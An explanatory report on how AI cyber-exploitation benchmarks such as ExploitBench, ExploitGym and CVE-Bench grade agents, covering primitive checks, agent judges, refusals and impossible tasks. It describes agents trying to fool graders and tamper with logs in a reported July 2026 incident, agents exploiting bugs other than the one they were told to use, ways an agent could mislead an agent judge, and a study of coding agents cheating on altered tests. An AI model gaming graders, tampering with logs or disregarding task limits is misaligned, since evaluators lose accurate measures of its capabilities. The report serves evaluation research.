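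The primitive grader handles the three upper tiers. Lee and Brumley added challenge functions to V8 itself, and the agent's script has to call them. To show that it can read anywhere in memory, the exploit must read a random 64-bit number, practically impossible to guess, that the grader places outside the heap sandbox. The grader gives the exploit the number's address. To show control of execution, the exploit must send the program to an address that the grader picked at random, and the grader checks for an exact match. To show code execution, it must give the program's main thread a random name chosen by the grader, which JavaScript normally has no way to do.

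The primitive grader runs the whole exercise three times, with different addresses and secrets each time, and credits a capability only if the script succeeds in all three. This defeats scripts that contain a fixed address, whether the agent found it in an earlier attempt or guessed it. Lee and Brumley audited 615 of their runs and found 429 such scripts, none of which earned credit.

The grader also needs a trustworthy way to receive results. An agent's script controls what V8 prints, so a grader that looked for the right answer in the printed output would accept a script that merely printed it. ExploitBench's challenge functions instead report through a separate, private pipe that the grader opens when it starts V8. This is much better than trusting printed text, but an agent that takes over V8 might be able to write to the pipe directly, so Lee and Brumley check transcripts afterwards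 for attempts to do this.

### What the models reached

Lee and Brumley ran every model three times on each of the 41 bugs, using the same simple agent software. The table shows the number of bugs on which each model reached each level in at least one run, with the control tier split in two.

| Model | Coverage | Triggering | Engine primitives | General primitives | Control of execution | Own code |
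|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

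Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27 when success means triggering the bug, and by 18 to 0 when it means running code. The order of the other models also depends on the definition. Gemini 3.1 Pro trails GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 at triggering bugs but leads both at building engine primitives. A single pass mark at any level would have hidden one of these facts.

The heap sandbox was the main obstacle for the models publicly available at the time. Five of them built primitives inside it, but only GPT-5.5 escaped it. Even Mythos Preview, on the bugs where it ran its own code at least once, typically did so in only two of the three runs.

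Changing the agent software changed the results, even though the success condition stayed the same. In a second set of runs, Lee and Brumley's software prompted agents to submit what they had or to keep going. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 built engine primitives on 22 bugs, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, and many more of its runs ended early in connection failures. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 bugs with the prompts and 18 without, and Cheng and colleagues count 21 bugs across the two sets. With OpenAI's Codex software, GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one bug.

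The published accounts differ on who ran the Claude models. Lee and Brumley write that they ran all the experiments themselves and that Anthropic supplied credits but was not involved in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, state that the company ran the Claude models and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Automatic grading makes this less of a problem, but checking someone else's transcripts is still weaker evidence than an independent run.

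In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have seen the older bugs in training, so it assembled 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed more recently, on which Astra scored 39.0%.

The newer bugs may be harder, but memorisation is difficult to rule out. Lee and Brumley argue that their grader doesn't reward it, because an address copied from a public write-up fails when the memory layout changes. Copied addresses do fail, but a well-written public exploit works out its addresses each time it runs, so a model that remembered one could adapt it and pass all three rounds.

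### Partial credit

A ladder records how far an agent got, but people who compare models usually want one number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the average share of 16 capabilities that each model reached. A model that triggered every bug in all three ways but never got further would average 5 capabilities out of 16. A model that showed all 16 on nine bugs, and only reached the faulty code on the other 32, would average about 5.1. The two would look nearly identical on a chart, which would hide the most important difference between them: only the second could take over a browser engine.

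In its version of the suite, Generality Labs gives a run the full 16 points once the agent runs its own code, even if it skipped some rungs. This is reasonable because Lee and Brumley's software ends the run at that point, so the agent can't go back for the rest. Generality Labs also reports the rate of code execution separately, which avoids the problem with averages.

Designers can also split an attack into subtasks and grade each one. BountyBench, for example, has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching a bug. The designer then has to decide how much each subtask is worth. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a method for rating the steps of a long attack before any model attempts it. Experts score each step on the skills it needs, such as reconnaissance or exploit development, usually from 0 to 10 according to how hard a human would find it. If a step has *n* skill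 scores, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, its overall difficulty is

ln(e^*c*₁ + … + e^*c*ₙ − (*n* − 1)).

A step's score depends mostly on the hardest skill it requires. For example, a step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for staying hidden scores 3.2 overall. The subtraction at the end of the formula ensures that skills scoring zero add nothing. Irregular uses the same formula to combine the scores of an attack's steps, then adds up to two points for the difficulty of planning the whole operation.

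Irregular applied the method to a published imitation of attacks by APT29, a hacking group that many governments and researchers link to Russian intelligence. Using stolen credentials to reach a second computer scored 3.4, and collecting data in the next step scored 0.8. The formula gives the harder step about 13 times the weight of the easier one. A grader that gave one point per step would weight them equally and overstate the ability of an agent that completed only the easy steps.

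Difficulty for humans may not match difficulty for models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on FrontierCyber. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the challenges Irregular rated Easy, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so the top rating did identify harder challenges, but the lower ratings barely predicted Sol's results. Weighting each success by its rating would carry those errors into the score.

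FrontierCyber credits unfinished attacks partly through its planted markers, which act as flags for intermediate steps. They include unusual strings, files and database entries, as well as the uniquely named phone app. An agent that finds a serious bug in a part of the system without markers may not trigger any. According to Help Net Security, human experts and a scoring agent therefore also look for partial results, such as a genuine bug or part of an exploit. The scoring agent compares transcripts with examples that experts have already graded.

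### What strictness costs

ExploitBench's three-round rule is designed to withhold credit from unreliable exploits. If an exploit works with probability *p* in each round, and the rounds are independent, it passes all three with probability *p*³. An exploit that works 90% of the time would therefore pass about 73% of the time, and one that works half the time would pass 12.5% of the time.

The rule is less strict than it looks, because agents can resubmit and they keep credit for a capability once they have shown it. An exploit that works half the time has about a 74% chance of passing at least once in ten submissions. An agent that submits the same exploit only once will probably get no credit, so the score depends partly on how often the agent resubmits. To measure reliability, a grader would have to run the finished exploit a fixed number of times and report how often it worked.

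Reliability matters more for some targets than for others. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one attempt, which makes a stable exploit more valuable. They describe a V8 bug whose public exploits depended on chance, while Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time. A grader that checks only for a captured flag would score them the same once both had succeeded. But if Thumbnailer restarts after every crash, an attacker can keep uploading photos, and an exploit that works half the time will succeed within four uploads about 94% of the time. A grader that failed this exploit for being unreliable would understate the danger to Thumbnailer.

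ExploitBench's test of code execution is strict in another way, accepting only code that runs on V8's main thread, where a web page's JavaScript runs. It rejects an attack that finishes on a background thread or by starting an existing helper program, even though such an attack may be real. Lee and Brumley accept missing these attacks because they want to measure how close an agent gets to attacking a deployed browser. They recommend ExploitGym's helper for counting how many bugs allow any code execution.

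An agent can also lose credit by writing a working exploit and never submitting it. By default, Generality Labs counts a run without a submission as an error, which doesn't lower the model's score. An optional setting sends the scripts left in the agent's workspace to the grader. Under the default, refusals also count as errors, because a model that refuses a task submits nothing. If a reader looks only at the valid runs, a model that often refuses could appear better at exploitation than it would be in use.

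### When a language model marks the answer

Lee and Brumley did not use language-model judges. They argue that such judges introduce their own biases and may give different verdicts on the same work. Their main worry is that a judge may confuse a primitive the agent claims to have with one it has demonstrated. This argument is strong when the question is whether an exploit works, since a program can check that directly. But no flag or memory test can establish whether an agent understood why a bug was dangerous, and for questions like that, a grader with a good rubric may be the best option.

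*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian et al., 2026) used automated judges in a study of this second kind. It examined when agents refuse to attack websites in sensitive fields such as healthcare and government. The study tested eight models on 20 deliberately vulnerable web pages, and a "proficiency" judge assessed whether the agent had succeeded on each.

The description of success is ambiguous. The text refers to an agent that "successfully exploited" the vulnerability, but the score is defined by whether the agent "successfully identified" it. Under the second wording, the judge could pass an agent that found the flaw and wrote detailed steps for attacking it without showing that they worked. On the Thumbnailer bug, those steps might describe an impossible attack.

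A study of refusals can sensibly accept written steps, because a model that writes a detailed attack plan has not refused, whether or not the plan works. In their hardest setting, Jones and colleagues asked agents only to plan a security assessment of real websites and forbade them to attack. They had no confirmed bugs to check the plans against, so they did not score proficiency in that setting.

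The ambiguity matters more for the study's "utility" score, which multiplies proficiency by the share of tasks the agent did not refuse. A model that refused everything, as GPT-5.2 did in the easiest setting, has zero utility regardless of the proficiency score the judge gave it. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 13% of the time and had the highest utility, at 74%. If the judge had overstated its proficiency by ten percentage points, its utility would be nearly nine points too high.

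## Whether the agent exploited the intended vulnerability

ExploitGym also relies on language models for part of its grading, since a flag alone doesn't reveal which bug the agent used. Wang and colleagues use an agent as the judge instead of a single model query, because tracing an exploit back to a bug can take several rounds of searching and reasoning. The judge has to catch agents that exploit a different, easier bug or reproduce a published exploit.

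ExploitGym's prompt warns agents that their exploit must rely on the given bug "for a meaningful primitive", such as the ability to read or write memory at will. An agent that merely triggers the bug and then gets in some other way does not meet this requirement. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a post by an analyst who also writes for Epoch AI's newsletter, reproduces the extract from the prompt, which the ExploitGym team supplied.

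### Flags and successes

The table gives both counts for every model, from the main runs with a two-hour limit and mitigations off.

| Model | Flags | Successes | Flags without a success | Successes as a share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 | 41.7% |
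| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 77.8% |
| All models | 575 | 369 | 206 | 64.2% |

For GPT-5.5, Wang and colleagues print a share of 56.7%, which would be correct for 119 successes. With 120, it is 57.1%.

More than a third of the flags did not count as successes. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 successes but only 16 flags. The ranking is the same on either count, except that GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.7 swap the last two places.

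A model may have a high share in the last column because it gives up early, not because it follows instructions well. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had decided the given bug was not exploitable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, while Opus 4.6 spent 67. An agent that stops so soon has little time to find a different bug, so it rarely captures a flag through one.

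### How agents left the intended path

Wang and colleagues read transcripts of these runs and found two patterns. In the more common one, the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the given bug while studying it, and switched to that flaw. In the Thumbnailer example, an agent reading the code that handles a photo's width might see that the code next to it doesn't check the length of the colour profile, and exploit that instead.

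Less often, the agent decided that the given bug could not be exploited and searched the rest of the program for another vulnerability. Some agents read source code, and a few ran a fuzzer.

Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of a research centre at the university where Wang works, presents these searches as "autonomous security reasoning in the wild". *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* describes hacking unrelated to the given bug as clearly beyond what the prompt asks for. These views are compatible, because finding a new bug after the first one proves useless takes ability, and using it for credit when the prompt forbids this shows a tendency to disregard instructions. The breach is mild as long as the agent attacks only the target it was given. Some agents may not have known they were breaking the rule, because it can be hard to say whether two missing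 checks in neighbouring lines are one bug or two.

### Should a different bug count?

One argument for counting every flag, whichever bug the agent exploited, is that real attackers don't care which bug gets them in. This assumes that a flag proves unauthorised code execution, which is true if the designers have blocked the easier ways to get the flag. It also assumes that exploiting a different bug takes at least as much skill as exploiting the intended one.

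The second premise is true when an agent finds a previously unknown flaw by fuzzing and then exploits it, because the agent has done the discovery work that ExploitGym normally does for it. The premise is doubtful in other cases. Every target is an old version of a program, and developers may since have fixed and described many other bugs in it. Wang and colleagues note that an agent may already know about some of them. An agent that remembers a well-known one gets the flag partly from memory, and that bug may be far easier to exploit than the one in the task.

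Wang and colleagues agree that the extra flags are an important sign of capability. They still use successes as their main measure, partly because they want to compare models on the same problem. If any bug counts, a task's difficulty depends on the easiest bug in the program, and the designers don't know which bug that is.

The tasks would also overlap. The 520 userspace tasks come from only 161 projects, and all 185 V8 tasks use versions of the same engine. A single powerful bug present in several of those versions could produce a flag in each, so a model that exploited only that bug might score as well as one that exploited ten different bugs.

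The other reason is that defenders often need to know how serious a particular bug is. Suppose Thumbnailer's developers are deciding whether to rush out the fix for the false-width bug. A flag captured through the colour profile doesn't help them decide, and it could mislead them, since the agent may have turned to the colour profile because the width bug looked harmless.

However, the strict rule scores a flag captured through another bug as a failure, even though the run may not have tested whether the agent could exploit the given one. An agent that switched to an easier flaw after 20 minutes might have succeeded with the original bug in the remaining 100 minutes. GPT-5.5 has 90 tasks left unresolved in this way and Mythos Preview has 69, so the comparison between them is less controlled than the rule makes it appear. Mythos Preview also had the extra file of instructions, which may have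 affected how often it kept to the given bug.

Having the agent continue after an unintended flag would easily fix part of the problem, but the time limit would have to allow for it.

### A suite with the looser rule

Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) accept flags in *CyberBinGym* that were won through a bug other than the intended one, even though four of them also worked on ExploitGym. They wanted to know whether a security update helps attackers break into machines that haven't installed it yet, so they count a break-in through any bug.

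In each of the 100 tasks, the agent gets two compiled versions of a program, one from before a bug was fixed and one from after, but no source code or description of the bug. The agent has to compare the two versions to work out what changed, then submit an input that triggers the bug and, if it can, a flag from a running copy of the old version.

Wijayadi and colleagues score the agent's input and the flag separately. The input must cause the expected memory error in the old version of the program and no failure in the fixed version, so this score depends on the target bug. For the flag, people read the transcript and reject the result if the agent took the flag directly from the test environment or used a command feature built into the program.

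| Agent and model | Triggered the target bug | Captured a valid flag by exploiting any bug |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 |

Some of Codex's flags may have come from bugs other than the intended ones, so we can't conclude that it turned 20 of its 88 bugs into attacks. Wijayadi and colleagues examined all 26 successful runs to see how the update had influenced them. In 17, differences between the two versions led the agent to the bug it exploited. In seven, the differences affected where the agent searched but didn't reveal that bug, and in two the influence was unclear. In four of the seven, Codex judged the fixed bug too weak and looked for a better one.

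Even the 17 may include attacks through a bug other than the target. The two versions typically differed by about a thousand lines of source code, some of which may have had nothing to do with the target bug's fix, so an agent comparing them could have found a different bug that the developers had fixed in the same period.

The looser rule still allows a controlled comparison if the experimenter changes what the agent is given. Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 tasks with and without the fixed version, and it captured five flags with it and two without it. Because the targets were the same both times, nobody had to decide which bug the agent had used to see whether the fixed version helped. A difference of three flags on 20 tasks is weak evidence, however.

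### Which score answers which question

For deciding who should have access to a model, the number of flags captured in ExploitGym is the more relevant count, because it includes attacks by any route. But agents captured those flags on old software with some of its defences turned off, and the judge's reasons for rejecting a flag still matter if the agent copied a published exploit. The number of successes is a better measure of how well a model develops an attack from a known bug. A developer assessing one bug needs the result for that task rather than either total.

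The choice between counting successes and counting flags can affect a conclusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen test suites into an index and concludes that Mythos Preview is much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. For ExploitGym, the index counts successes. Mythos Preview has 31% more successes than GPT-5.5 but only 8% more flags, so ExploitGym would support the conclusion much less strongly if the index counted flags. The conclusion has other support, including the large gap on ExploitBench.

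Results also varied between runs of the same model. In a separate experiment with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview had 127 successes after two hours, 30 fewer than in the main runs. The longer limit may have changed how it used its time, but a difference this large is still a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a lead of 16 flags.

Requiring an agent to trigger the intended bug is fair only if the agent knows about the requirement. Epoch AI doubts that CyberGym's prompt makes this clear enough. The prompt asks only for a crash, but a crash counts only if it does not occur in the fixed version of the program. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's finding that leading models crash the program more than 95% of the time when any bug counts. Some of the lower official scores may therefore reflect agents that stopped at the first crash, thinking they had finished.

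### How accurate the agent judge is

Wang and colleagues used two judges, Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them the same prompt and files. To check the judges, two members of the team independently labelled 59 runs from various agents and all three kinds of target, then settled their disagreements. They excluded one run that both had marked "unsure". Of the other 58, 30 used the intended bug and 28 did not.

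The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the human label in all 58 cases, and the Claude judge agreed in 56. Wang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

For the Claude judge, *p*ₒ is 0.966 and *p*ₑ is about 0.502, which gives 0.931. The GPT-5.5 judge scored 1.00.

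The Claude judge made two errors, both times accepting an exploit for an unrelated bug. That is 7% of the 28 runs it should have rejected, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 24%. The GPT-5.5 judge correctly rejected all 28, which is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12% on such runs.

The human reviewers also checked something narrower than the question in the prompt: they labelled only whether the exploit reached and triggered the vulnerable code. On Thumbnailer, an exploit might trigger the width bug to no effect and then take over the program through the colour profile. It would pass the reviewers' test as described but break the rule in the prompt. The labels also do not test whether the judges can recognise a copy of a published exploit, because a copied exploit for the intended bug would trigger the vulnerable code too.

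In the main experiment, both judges examined the 313 flags captured by the five models that Anthropic did not run. They agreed on 294 (93.9%), and human reviewers decided the other 19. The Claude judge was the more lenient one in about half of the disagreements.

Human review of split verdicts is a sensible use of limited time, but it can't catch an error that both judges make. The 58 labelled runs contained no shared errors, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the 313 flags, so the agreement rate mostly reflects how the judges, one of which was GPT-5.5 itself, handled that model's runs.

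Cheng and colleagues say Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The Claude judge was the only judge for these trials, so there were no split verdicts to send to a person. The two models captured 262 of the 575 flags, including those that produced the highest score.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *F* be a model's flags, *A* the number the judge accepted, and *f* the share of unintended exploits that it wrongly accepts. If it never rejects a valid exploit, the true number of successes is

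(*A* − *fF*) / (1 − *f*).

At the measured error rate of 7%, Mythos Preview would have about 152 true successes instead of 157, and Opus 4.6 about 13 instead of 15. At 24%, the top of the confidence interval, they would have about 135 and 8. Mythos Preview would still be ahead of GPT-5.5, which has 120, but Opus 4.6 could fall behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has 12. The disagreements in the main experiment make it plausible that some successes were wrongly rejected, which would raise these counts.

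Opus 4.6 also judged its own runs, which raises the possibility of favouritism. It showed no obvious sign of this, rejecting 21 of its 36 flags.

### Runs that try to mislead the judge

The 58 labelled runs were ordinary attempts at the tasks, and Wang and colleagues do not report that any agent tried to mislead the judge. An agent that did try would have considerable influence over the evidence, because it writes the exploit and any comments in it, and its actions and explanations fill much of the transcript. It could claim that an exploit depended on the given bug when it didn't.

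An error rate from ordinary runs is a poor guide to such cases. Suppose the judge has a blind spot that comes up by chance in one run in a hundred. It would probably not appear among 58 labelled runs and would have little effect on the scores. But an agent that discovered it could exploit it in every run, and agents that could communicate could tell each other about it. To estimate the error rate under these conditions, evaluators would have to test the judge on runs designed to fool it.

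Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that during the July 2026 incident, agents spent several days trying to get this suite's scorer to accept cheats and also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI had left the agent judge out of that run, so the incident doesn't show how well the judge would have resisted these attempts.

Evaluators could settle some cases without relying on the agent's account by running the finished exploit against a copy of the program with only the intended bug fixed. If the exploit still captures the flag, it didn't need that bug. If it fails, the result is less clear, because even a small fix can move code and data in memory and break an exploit that used a different bug.

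## Impossible tasks and successes the grader misses

Claude Mythos Preview failed 741 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in its main run. In 69 of them, it captured the flag through a bug other than the one it was given. The other 672 runs ended without a flag, and they all count as zero in the published score, whether the agent refused the task, ran out of time or was given a bug that nobody could exploit.

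### Six reasons for a fail

| Reason | What happened | What is known for ExploitGym | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | An exploit exists, but the agent could not write it | No count | A known exploit for the task |
| Refusal | The agent declined on safety grounds | 36 tasks for GPT-5.4, 23 for GLM-5.1 | The transcript |
| Timeout | The limit ended the run while the agent was still working | 36% of tasks for GPT-5.5, 24% for Mythos Preview | A longer run |
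| Early stopping | The agent gave up with time left | Frequent for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | A run in which the agent has to continue |
| Impossible task | The bug cannot produce the required result | Perhaps 30–40% of tasks | Proof that no exploit exists |
| Grader fault | The attack worked, but the grader failed it | None among the 30 valid exploits in the test of the agent judges | A check of the run by hand |

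Refusals are easy to count and make little difference here. Leaving out GPT-5.4's 36 refusals would raise its score from 6.0% to 6.3%.

Timeouts are more common, but their meaning depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit from two hours to six, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and almost none after that, while Mythos Preview kept adding more. A Mythos Preview run that timed out may therefore have succeeded with more time, while extra time probably wouldn't have helped Opus 4.6.

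Timeouts explain only some of the failures. About 323 of GPT-5.5's runs timed out. Another 120 succeeded and 90 captured the flag through other bugs, which leaves about 365 runs, or 41%, that ended before the limit without a flag. The same calculation for Mythos Preview leaves about 456 runs, just over half. Both figures would be higher if some of the runs that timed out had already captured a flag. The runs that ended early without a flag are the hardest to interpret, because the agent may have given up too soon or may have correctly seen that the bug could not be exploited to get one.

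### When the agent calls a task impossible

In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested how much capability early stopping hides. They ran two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on the 41 V8 bugs in ExploitBench and allowed 2,000 turns instead of the usual 300. One of the suite's original rules ends a run when the agent replies without using a tool, for instance to say it is stuck. DeepSeek ended 96.7% of its runs this way and MiMo 92.7%, so the longer limit alone would have made very little difference.

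Kang and colleagues then had the software answer each such reply with a request to keep working. Whenever the record of the run grew too long, the agent summarised it and started again from the summary. DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 to 4.90 of ExploitBench's 16 capabilities, and MiMo's rose from 3.02 to 5.39.

In their summaries, the agents often declared some capability impossible, at least once in 82.9% of DeepSeek's runs and 49.4% of MiMo's. Some of these verdicts were wrong. In the cases that Kang and colleagues could compare, DeepSeek later achieved 10.6% of the capabilities it had ruled out, and MiMo achieved 13.7%. Runs without such a verdict reached the same capabilities about twice as often. That doesn't prove that the verdicts held the agents back, since an agent may write "impossible" because it is already stuck.

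Kang and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered by telling the model to record only that it had "not yet found a way" to achieve a capability. They also restarted the agent from a summary whenever it began stopping repeatedly. On the 21 bugs where Mythos Preview had run its own code, MiMo reached 67.0% of the capabilities over three runs per bug, compared with 53.3% when the software only prompted it to continue and 32.4% under the original rule. It ran its own code on five of those bugs, up from none.

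The restarts probably helped more than the wording. Without the new wording, DeepSeek's average on these bugs fell from 6.65 capabilities to 6.14, and without the restarts it fell to 5.32. When the software only prompted DeepSeek to continue, its average gain shrank from 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200 to 0.04 between turns 501 and 600.

This evidence covers only two models on one kind of target, but it casts doubt on the early stops in ExploitGym. Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks there, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6, and spent about $3.40 per task, compared with $21.76 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7's low score may reflect how readily it stops more than how well it writes exploits.

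### How many tasks have a solution

Wang and colleagues could tell which failures were the agent's fault if they had a working exploit for every task, but they don't, because exploits are so hard to write. The *CVE-Bench* paper reports that reproducing and exploiting one of the benchmark's bugs takes 5 to 24 person-hours. At that rate, ExploitGym's 898 tasks would take about 4,500 to 21,500 person-hours. The true figure would probably be higher, since CVE-Bench's critical web bugs are likely to be easier to exploit than bugs in a browser engine or an operating system.

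A working exploit proves that a bug is exploitable, but a month of failed attempts by an expert doesn't prove that it isn't, so checking whether an impossible task can be solved would never end.

Designers can avoid impossible tasks by accepting only bugs with a known attack. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes AgentXploit-Bench, which has 72 tasks built from vulnerabilities in 12 projects. Each vulnerability permits a concrete harm, such as running commands or stealing data. In one mode, the agent receives a description of the vulnerability and the goal of the attack. An agent that succeeds in this mode but fails the full task could exploit the vulnerability but not find it. Requiring a known attack, however, makes the suite much smaller and excludes bugs that nobody yet knows how to exploit.

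In an email quoted by *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, ExploitGym's designers gave a rough estimate that 60–70% of its 898 tasks are solvable with the normal mitigations off. That would leave between 269 and 359 tasks without a solution. The post doesn't explain how the designers arrived at the estimate, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

| | Share of all 898 tasks | Share of the solvable tasks |
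|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (120 successes) | 13.4% | 19–22% |
| Mythos Preview (157 successes) | 17.5% | 25–29% |
| All models and runs together (239 tasks) | 26.6% | 38–44% |

Removing impossible tasks from the denominator raises every model's score by the same proportion, so it doesn't change their ranking. It matters more for judging how close a model is to the maximum score. If GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% comes from the same setting, it has solved between 69% and 81% of the solvable tasks. A future model's score could level off at 65% because no solvable tasks remain, and a reader who expected a maximum of 100% would think that about a third of the tasks could still be solved. A score well above 70% would mean that the estimate of how many tasks are solvable was too low or that the grader was marking failed attempts as successes.

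The last row of the table gives a minimum for the number of solvable tasks. In the two-hour runs, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 186 different tasks between them, including 91 that both solved, and the other models added four. The six-hour runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 brought the total to 239. Unless the agent judge made mistakes, all 239 have a solution.

No model solved any of the other 659 tasks in any run, and for most of them nobody yet knows whether a solution exists. Pooling more runs could settle some cases, but each extra run adds another chance of a mistaken pass. The figure of 239 combines results from several models, so it isn't a single agent's score, although an attacker who can try several models on the same bug gets some of the same benefit.

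The share of solvable tasks is probably lower with mitigations on. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* points out that OpenAI may have used that setting in July, in which case its agents could have faced an even larger share of impossible tasks.

### Crediting a correct "not exploitable"

Suppose the false-width bug in Thumbnailer can only crash the program. One agent studies it for an hour, works out why the overflow can't reach anything useful, and reports that the bug is not exploitable. Another makes the same claim after five minutes, but is guessing. Both get zero on ExploitGym. Thumbnailer's developers would value the first report because it shows that the fix is less urgent.

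To credit the first agent, the evaluator has to know that the task is impossible, and one way to know is to design it that way. The designer could take a bug with a known exploit and build a second version of the program with inaccessible memory directly after the photo's buffer. The malformed photo would still crash this version, but any overrun would stop the program before it changed anything else. Experts would have to confirm that there was no way around the barrier. The agent would then face two similar tasks with different correct answers.

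The scoring would need care too. If 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible, an agent that answered "not exploitable" every time would be right on 30–40% of them, about twice Mythos Preview's score. Let *u* be the share of impossible tasks, and suppose that a correct "not exploitable" earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points. Giving that answer every time earns an average of

*u* − *c*(1 − *u*)

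points per task. This is zero or less if *c* is at least *u*/(1 − *u*), which is 0.43 when 30% of tasks are impossible and 0.67 when 40% are. A simpler solution is to report two rates, one for exploits on the solvable tasks and one for correct reports on the impossible ones.

Evaluators can do half of this check with existing results. If one agent calls a bug unexploitable and another exploits it in the same setting, the first agent was wrong. Evaluators could count these errors for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ExploitGym's 239 solved tasks.

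### Graders that break when an attack works

A successful attack can also disrupt the grader. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) reports several cases in which CVE-Bench's grader crashed or hung and the suite recorded a fail. Bulanek, who founded Penetrify, a company that sells automated security tests, noticed the problem while running an agent on the suite.

CVE-Bench's software queries a small web service to check whether the attack has met any of its eight objectives. According to Bulanek, if the service hits an error, it returns an error page instead of a result. The software can't parse the page, so it scores the run as a failed attack.

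He describes three causes. The grader for LoLLMS, a web application for language models, checks the list of processes and crashes if it finds one that has ended but hasn't been cleaned up. A disruptive attack can leave such a process behind. The general check for code execution opens a command shell that loads the target's start-up files, so it can hang if the attack has changed them. Other steps wait for a process or a reply with no time limit, and one grading step stayed blocked for hours.

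Bulanek reproduced the first fault without a model. He ran the suite's reference solution on a LoLLMS task, and the grader passed it. After he added a leftover process, the grader crashed and the suite scored a fail, although the attack had met its objective. If his account is accurate, the test was well controlled. *cve bench*, a third-party copy of an early version of the code, supports part of his account. The copy includes a separate LoLLMS grader and puts the grading files in the same container as the vulnerable application, where the side effects of an attack could reach them. The evidence for the crashes comes only from Bulanek, who says he has sent the maintainers a report and proposed repairs.

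The effect on scores is unknown. Bulanek's agent reported critical findings in one run that received no verdict, but it may not have met an objective. He writes that on other LoLLMS tasks the agent found a vulnerability but met no objective, and that the grader correctly failed it. A clumsy attack could also break the grader without achieving anything.

These faults can only lower scores, however, and they probably lower the scores of the most disruptive agents most. With 40 tasks, each missed success lowers a score by 2.5 percentage points. Bulanek puts the best published result at about 13%, or roughly five tasks, so missing two successes would be a serious error.

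His main fix gives a crashed grader its own outcome, separate from pass and fail, so that someone looks into the run. He also sets a time limit on every wait. *CVE-Bench v2.0* mentions a related source of missed credit, in which agents reach a goal by a legitimate path that the evaluation doesn't capture.

### Impossible tasks as a test for cheating

If the designer knows that a task is impossible, any pass is false credit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses such tasks to measure how often coding agents cheat. NIST cites the experiment for its finding that more capable models generally cheated more.

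Zhong and colleagues took programming tasks from two established suites and had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the written description. For example, a test might require 5 where the description implies 4. The instructions told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an agent that obeyed them could not pass.

An altered test might still accept an honest answer by mistake. Zhong and colleagues checked for this in SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from large projects, by running each altered test on the original correct solution and on the unchanged program. They removed the tests that either one passed, which were 8.8% of one type of altered test and 3.4% of the other. They couldn't do this for LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, because it has no standard solutions.

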